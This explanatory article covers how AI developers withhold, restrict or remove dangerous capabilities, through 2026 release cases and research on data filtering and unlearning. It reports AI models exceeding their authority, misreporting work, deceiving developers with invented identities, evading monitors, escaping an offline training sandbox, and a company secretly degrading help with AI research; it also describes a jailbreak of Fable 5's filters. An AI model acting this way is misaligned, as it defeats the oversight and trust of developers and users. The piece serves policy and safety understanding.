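# Voluntary renunciation and withholding of dangerous AI capabilities and model weights

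## What it means to withhold, give up or dismantle an AI capability

Technological restraint is a decision by a state, company or laboratory not to build, keep, use or share a technology when it could. South Africa showed restraint when it dismantled the nuclear weapons it had built. The Information reported that in April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, with selected partners but withheld it from the public, which was also a form of restraint. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that the only realistic answer to some future technologies was "relinquishment", meaning limits on their development. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it.

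Maas's "indefinitely" is too strict for AI, where a developer may hold a model back for a few weeks and then sell it. The wider definition covers three different acts. Withholding means keeping a finished model from some or all outside users while still possessing it. Renunciation is a declared decision not to have or seek a capability. Dismantlement means destroying or removing a capability the actor already has. Understanding why these acts differ so much for AI requires knowing what an AI developer owns.

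### Weights, training and serving

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training a language model starts with random weights. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the developer also pays for data, failed attempts and skilled staff.

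The next stage is fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers also use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who holds the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The copy works as well as the original, so anyone with the copy and enough computing power to run it has the whole capability without paying for the training. A stolen warhead design is much less useful because the thief would still need to obtain plutonium.

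For this reason, many developers never release the model's weights. They serve the model instead, running it on machines they control while customers send in requests and get back answers. A developer can change the terms of such a service or switch it off overnight. Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they publish its weights for anyone to download (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

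Serving also lets a developer offer different levels of access to the same model's capabilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. The public could not easily get the hacking ability out of Fable 5, but Anthropic still possessed it.

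### Forms of restraint

The table sets out the main forms that restraint takes in AI, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Form of restraint | What the actor still possesses | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | The full weights, free for internal use | A decision to release |
| Limiting access to chosen users | The full weights, plus income and feedback from those users | Admitting more users |
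| Keeping the weights closed | Control of the file, and the option to sell access | Publishing the file, which is then final |
| Refusing certain uses | The full weights, with the refused ability intact | Rewriting a contract or turning off a filter |
| Removing a capability from the model | An altered model, and often a stored copy of the original | Fine-tuning, or going back to the stored copy |
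| Stopping training | Earlier models, partly trained versions, data, code, chips and staff | Restarting, with the lost time gone for good |
| Deleting the weights | Data, code, chips and know-how | Paying for the training again |

A developer that delays release, limits access, keeps its weights closed or refuses certain uses gives up revenue, influence or goodwill but keeps the capability. During a delay, its staff can still use the model, including to build the next one, so its lead over everyone else may grow. Delay can also give software makers time to repair flaws before attackers get the same tools. Withholding protects against misuse by outsiders, but because the developer still has the model, it does little to prevent misuse by the developer or theft by others.

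Keeping weights closed is unusual in this order because it is trivial to undo, yet publishing the weights is the only step in the table that nobody can reverse. Delay, selective access and enforced refusals all depend on closed weights, since a developer that has published its weights has nothing left to delay and cannot check who uses them.

Removing a capability goes further because it changes the weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or it can train the finished model to lose an ability. If the developer keeps an unaltered version, it has removed the capability only from what other people receive.

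A developer that stops training forgoes a model that does not exist yet, and if it announces the decision, this is a renunciation. Deleting weights comes closest to dismantling a warhead, but unlike a warhead, weights may exist in several copies, including backups and copies on rented servers, and the deletion is complete only when all of them are gone. Even then the developer keeps what scholars of nuclear weapons call latency, the ability to build or rebuild a capability quickly after giving it up. Its engineers remember which designs worked, so it does not have to pay to learn this again, and the remaining cost of rebuilding falls as chips improve.

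### When restraint is voluntary

Restraint is voluntary when the actor could have acted otherwise, expected some gain from acting otherwise, and was not compelled to hold back. Each condition excludes a class of events that could be mistaken for restraint.

The requirement that the actor could have done otherwise excludes failure, such as a training run that collapses. It also excludes cases where the option never occurred to anyone. Maas lists the flying shuttle, which reached weavers only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. The requirement of expected gain excludes lack of demand, as when a company shelves a product that no customer wants or retires an old model because a better one has replaced it. The absence of compulsion excludes obedience to law. Together with the ability to do otherwise, it also excludes denial, in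 which one party prevents another from obtaining a technology, as when export controls stop a country from buying advanced chips.

Commercial delay is harder to exclude from the definition. A developer might hold a finished model for a month because it lacks the servers to run it for everyone, or because it wants to launch on the same day as a rival. It could have released the model and earned something, and nobody forced it to wait. The definition can exclude such delays by comparing what the developer expected to gain from releasing the model immediately with what it expected to gain from waiting. This developer expected to earn more by waiting, so it gave up nothing. A developer that waits even though it expects to lose by it does meet the definition. In practice motives are mixed, and a company that delays for safety may also hope for a better reputation or fear a lawsuit.

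Maas concedes that the reasons behind past decisions are hard to separate. In some of his cases the actors thought the technology unworkable or too expensive. In others the cause was infighting or political instability, and only in a few does he find real concern about risks, treaties, standing or public opinion. But he also warns that people looking back at an abandoned technology tend to undercount restraint, because they assume that it was never viable and that the actor would otherwise have raced for it. He counts Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, which was planned but never built, as deliberate non-pursuit, though a sceptic could answer that no army had a use for a bomb that size.

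Another of his examples shows that expected consequences can compel restraint even when no law does. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. An AI company that receives a polite request from a government can likewise be deterred by what it expects to happen if it refuses.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

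*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's handling of new AI models as a de facto licensing system operating under an unpublished framework. Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. If he is right, an American developer that withholds a powerful model may be complying with the government rather than acting voluntarily.

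The arrangement is formally voluntary. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

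Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to officials on the evening of June 11. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours the next day trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. According to a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened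 criminal and civil penalties. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users within about five hours of receiving the letter.

Anthropic suspended access to the models under threat of legal punishment, so this was not voluntary restraint. It could physically have kept them running and stood to gain from doing so. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that it was complying with a legal directive and disagreed with it. The Commerce Department was using Anthropic to deny a technology to foreigners. American customers, whom the order did not cover, also lost access because Anthropic had no workable way of serving them alone. Anthropic kept the weights throughout.

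Anthropic still had a choice in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the government's request (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Four members of Congress later asked Lutnick whether and when anyone had invited the developer to pause voluntarily (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If Amodei had agreed, the same users could have lost access to the same models, but the episode would have been recorded as the company's own decision.

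Anthropic defended keeping the model available by arguing that a pause would have protected nobody. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. However, it also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests.

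The department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Both models returned the next day, although only approved organisations could use Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. If Anthropic now delays a model after such coordination, outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether the company or the government made the decision.

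### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies on June 26 and to the public on July 9.

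OpenAI clearly could have done otherwise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and called the change bad news. Whether it acted without compulsion is disputed. Shortly before the public release, a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that no permission was required and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". This claim has some legal support. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing scheme without statutory authority. According to a source who spoke to Axios, OpenAI had also been working with officials on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

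Fear of government punishment probably explains some decisions to withhold a model. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that a programme is voluntary only in name if the government punishes companies that decline its requests, and that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Officials described the export controls on Anthropic as a response to failed persuasion, so OpenAI could work out what might follow a refusal without an explicit threat.

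OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limited preview the strongest path to broader availability within weeks. This suggests that the company expected refusing the request to delay the wide release, so it may have given up little overall by agreeing. But OpenAI also gave a reason of its own. Although the strongest version of the model had not crossed the company's critical threshold for cyber risk, benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model, and OpenAI cited that uncertainty as grounds for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Still, Altman's remark about the planned open launch makes it likely that the request was the main reason for the limited preview.

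The GPT-5.6 preview was therefore neither fully voluntary nor fully compelled, so it is weak evidence of what a developer will do unprompted. It looks almost identical to Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April, when a strong model also went to a few partners but not to the public. Anthropic refused such a request in June, and its models were shut down the same day. A refusal without consequences would show that developers are free to say no.

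## AI models that developers kept back from release

In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to write harmful text. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over concern that people would use it to break into computer systems. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did things that nobody had authorised. Concern about malicious users played little part in that decision.

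| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Risk of fake news, spam and impersonation | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its work |
| Who kept access | OpenAI and a few research groups | Anthropic and about 50 organisations, later about 200 | OpenAI |
| How long the public waited | Nine months for the full model | Nine weeks for a safeguarded successor | Seven weeks for a successor |
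| What ended the wait | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, and outsiders had already published a copy | Anthropic released Fable 5, with filters against hacking requests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### GPT-2 and its staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by present standards, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. According to an Economist article carried by Mint, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare.

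OpenAI then released larger versions in stages: one with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Between stages, it looked for signs of misuse and let several university groups study the larger versions. If serious abuse had appeared after one stage, OpenAI could have stopped before the next.

Other people could build GPT-2 because OpenAI had described its method and the training text came from public web pages. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy, but he later decided against publishing it. In August, six months into OpenAI's delay, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a copy of the full-size model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing to train.

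No disaster followed from GPT-2 or the far stronger models that came after it, and the episode made later warnings less credible. OpenAI was guessing at a harm it had not observed, while Anthropic had more evidence in 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its cybersecurity skills, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model. In testing, the model found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. It also wrote exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in, without human help. Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold the model. Because Anthropic went beyond its own rules, this case is better evidence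 of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The company spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems before giving them access, a precaution it had never taken before.

Outside the company, Anthropic gave access to defenders. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in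 a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Partners could repair their systems with a tool that competitors outside the programme could not buy. Anthropic responded partly by admitting more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, it added about 150 from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had them. The White House had urged Anthropic in late April not to widen access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

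The Economist raised the suspicion that this was good marketing. Anthropic had built the model and run the tests, and it stood to profit if customers believed its product was dangerously brilliant. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. The Economist nevertheless took the warning seriously, partly because Google had joined the programme even though it competes with Anthropic in AI and had little reason to help advertise a rival.

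Outsiders had trouble settling the question because withholding a model also keeps it from independent researchers. Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing more than 200 pages of test results, in its first system card for a model it was not selling generally. It also let government bodies and other outside groups run their own tests, though it chose which groups could do so. For flaws that nobody had yet fixed, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. A hash doesn't reveal what a document contains, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches the hash, so Anthropic could not invent the flaws afterwards.

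Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, to the public on June 9. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, Fable 5's filters flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, which the system then refused or passed to a weaker model. Anthropic had also deliberately made Fable 5 give worse help with building advanced AI, without telling users. After an outcry from developers, it agreed to notify users, but the newsletter still objected that Anthropic was hindering people who might compete with it, which is a risk when a company decides which abilities are too dangerous to sell.

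On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. It released Fable 5 a week later, and within two days Amazon's researchers reported a way around the filters, which led to the forced withdrawal. In October Anthropic replaced the single partner programme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

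### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but called the launch off on September 28. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model relied on external tools when that was unsafe, gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done, and sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission.

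Jain explained the fault as one side of a trade-off. Developers want an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to keep going when it meets an obstacle. But an agent trained to get past obstacles such as broken web pages may also get past restrictions that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but more inclined to overstep.

Choosing trustworthy partners, as Anthropic had done, would not have helped much here, because a model can exceed its instructions even when its user is honest, including when that user is an OpenAI engineer. In AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe in-house as well, but set an "extremely high bar" for those it shipped to users. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the cancelled model internally, according to ITPro's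 *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

The charge of marketing is weaker here, partly because OpenAI was admitting that its product deceives users. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected the charge but pointed out that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI also made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, when it would have liked a new model to show.

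OpenAI's decision kept a more dangerous model off the market, but the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

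OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, nearly two months after the cancellation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It had kept the expensive part of GPT-6.1, the base model, and said in September that it would continue building versions of GPT-6 from it. The faults that led to the cancellation seem only partly fixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as people intend, but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. Since the comparison is with GPT-6, the new model may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

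### What a delay buys

Delay helps most when other people can use the time to make themselves safer, as they could with Mythos Preview. A software flaw stays dangerous until users install a patch, and before that someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and tell the maintainers, who write the patch. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic reported that the slow part was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. It had warned in April that securing the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. The nine-week delay allowed time for only a small part of that work.

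The gain from Mythos Preview itself is also hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that serious vulnerabilities disclosed at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were also spending far more on searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

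Epoch AI found a much clearer advance in writing exploits. An attacker needs both a flaw and a working exploit for it. Earlier models could rarely write exploits that let the attacker run any code they liked on the target machine, but Mythos Preview often could. The case for withholding it therefore rests mainly on this skill, which attackers could not easily get elsewhere in April.

The developer can also use a delay to build safeguards. Anthropic planned to introduce new filters on a less capable model first, to learn from less harmful failures. The time available for either purpose depends on how soon somebody else offers the same capability.

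### How soon rivals caught up

Anthropic estimated in April that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Within about three weeks, AISI published results that put this in doubt. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

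Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to their models' ability to find security vulnerabilities, but they differed over whether to sell the rest of the model. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, observed that GPT-5.5 was on general sale. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos might look pointless if the two models were equal, but OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5, as Axios noted, and gave a less guarded version only to vetted defenders.

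Epoch AI later concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were not equal. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (range three to 13) and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (range one to five), though these margins of error are wide. Some of the early comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. In a second AISI attack simulation, the finished version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

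On September 3 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber risk. With suitable tools, the model could discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview in similar terms less than five months earlier. The companies used different tests, but Anthropic's lead was probably shorter than six months, the low end of its estimate.

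AI is progressing so quickly that any such estimate is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI calculated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

### Open-weight models and the limits of withholding

OpenAI's competing models were less worrying because OpenAI also filtered requests and could ban users. Developers lack that control over open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months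 earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

Cost was not a barrier for attackers either. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards did not stop AISI, which asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

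A lag of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would end between August and early November 2026. AISI warned against using its result to make such a forecast because it could not tell whether open-weight developers would reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Its findings also apply only to cybersecurity.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought such progress had made it pointless to debate who should have access. He read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody could now confine these abilities to well-meaning users. This is a good argument against relying on withholding forever, but it is less persuasive against a short delay, because a hospital that installs a patch in month three is protected from an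 attacker who gets the model in month five.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. It can publish a safer version to correct a mistake, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. By contrast, when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters, Anthropic could add a new classifier for every user at once.

If any one developer publishes a dangerous model, it undoes the restraint of all the others. Suppose that each of *n* developers independently publishes such a model with probability *p*. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, this is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten. To keep the overall chance at 10% with ten developers, each would have to reduce its own to about 1%.

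Developers are not equally cautious, and the least cautious has the most influence on the result. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of publishing and a tenth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one publishes is 54%. Reducing the nine careful developers' chances to zero would lower it only to 50%. In a related problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, any member of a group can act for everyone, and the member who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act, even if all of them mean well. This happened on a small scale when developers copied GPT-2. Leahy kept his version private, but that made no difference to the public once Gokaslan and Cohen had published theirs.

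Developers' decisions are not independent, though, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Developers see similar test results, and American ones answer to the same government, so they may tend to hold back together. If five developers, each with a 10% chance of releasing, always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 10% instead of 41%. Competition can raise the chance. Jackson expected Anthropic to be tempted to exploit OpenAI's delay, and saw huge incentives for Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which trailed both, to ignore safety concerns and launch. In the extreme case, if each of the five released only when the others held back, the chance would be 50%.

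In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Each additional company adds a chance that such a model will be released, so withholding is better at delaying release by months than at preventing it permanently.

### The debate over never releasing some models

By November 2026, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to do more than delay releases. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. One proposal was to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. Outsiders might then get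 some of the benefit through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

The sources were anonymous, so the report cannot show how common these views are. They told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, a worry that has some support in published tests. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it did release, OpenAI acknowledges that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

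Keeping these models in-house would stop customers from misusing them but would do much less about the danger the sources described, because the models had been hard to control in the companies' own tests. ITPro observed that recent break-ins to outside systems by AI agents had largely come from internal evaluations, not from customers. On September 20, an OpenAI model that was supposed to be training offline exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Mint.

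An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to how it uses its own models, and that it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Permanent withholding would also leave the companies with abilities that nobody else had. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice faults, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills doubt that anyone will find a way to control such systems, and they want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

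## Removing a capability from a model and deleting its weights

A developer that keeps a dangerous model in-house still has the dangerous capability. To give up only that capability, it can filter dangerous material out of the training data or suppress the knowledge after training, a method called unlearning. Deleting the weights gives up the whole model. Much of the research on filtering and unlearning concerns open-weight models, where any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights.

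### Filtering the training data

A model has trouble learning material that is missing from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore filtered a language model's training data to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They had another model extract a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, checked the rest and removed those it scored as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

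The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on all of it. It tested them with public multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the answer choices, those trained on filtered text did no better than guessing. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

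The removal also survived fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But computing on this scale is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of undoing the filter in such models at less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing. The harmless research dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and text about real weapons would be harder to obtain.

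This obstacle disappears where the data is public. Maiwald's team, which included researchers from AISI, trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Such models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Leaving out the viral proteins made the largest model clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect them but hardly changed its performance on other proteins. The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences, which anyone can download, and recovered nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a barrier for much larger ones.

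Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise innocent documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They targeted medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model did slightly worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and not noticeably worse in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the biggest commercial models are hundreds of times larger than any in these experiments.

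A developer can also use the discarded documents to push the model away from the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion weights then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to regain the medical knowledge as it did after filtering alone. This was still only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the original training. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues), because *DETER* measured how well the model predicted medical text and *Deep Ignorance* measured how well it answered questions.

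### Unlearning after training

Unlearning can start from a finished model, whereas filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out of the training data before training. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of texts on other subjects. It then adjusts the weights to disrupt the model's internal processing of the forget set, while penalising changes to its processing of the retain set. It stops when the model fails questions on the unwanted subject but still answers others normally.

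Unlearning, which removes a capability from a trained model, costs far less than training a new one, but the knowledge often comes back quickly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model with eight billion weights. Such a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and these lists vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Earlier unlearning methods mainly changed the model along these shared directions, and fine-tuning on related text easily reversed the changes.

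In their analysis, fine-tuning for *T* steps reverses roughly 1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*) of a change along a direction with variance σ², where *c* is a constant. If fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The team therefore designed a method that concentrates its changes in low-variance directions.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, the team made the model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and questioned it about the rest. The retraining did not include those answers, so if the model could give them again, that would suggest the knowledge had still been there. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

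| | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Hazardous biology after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 65.1% | Not applicable |
| RMU, an older standard method | 26.7% | 45.5% | 49.8% |
| Combined method of Xiao and colleagues | 22.8% | 64.5% | 26.4% |

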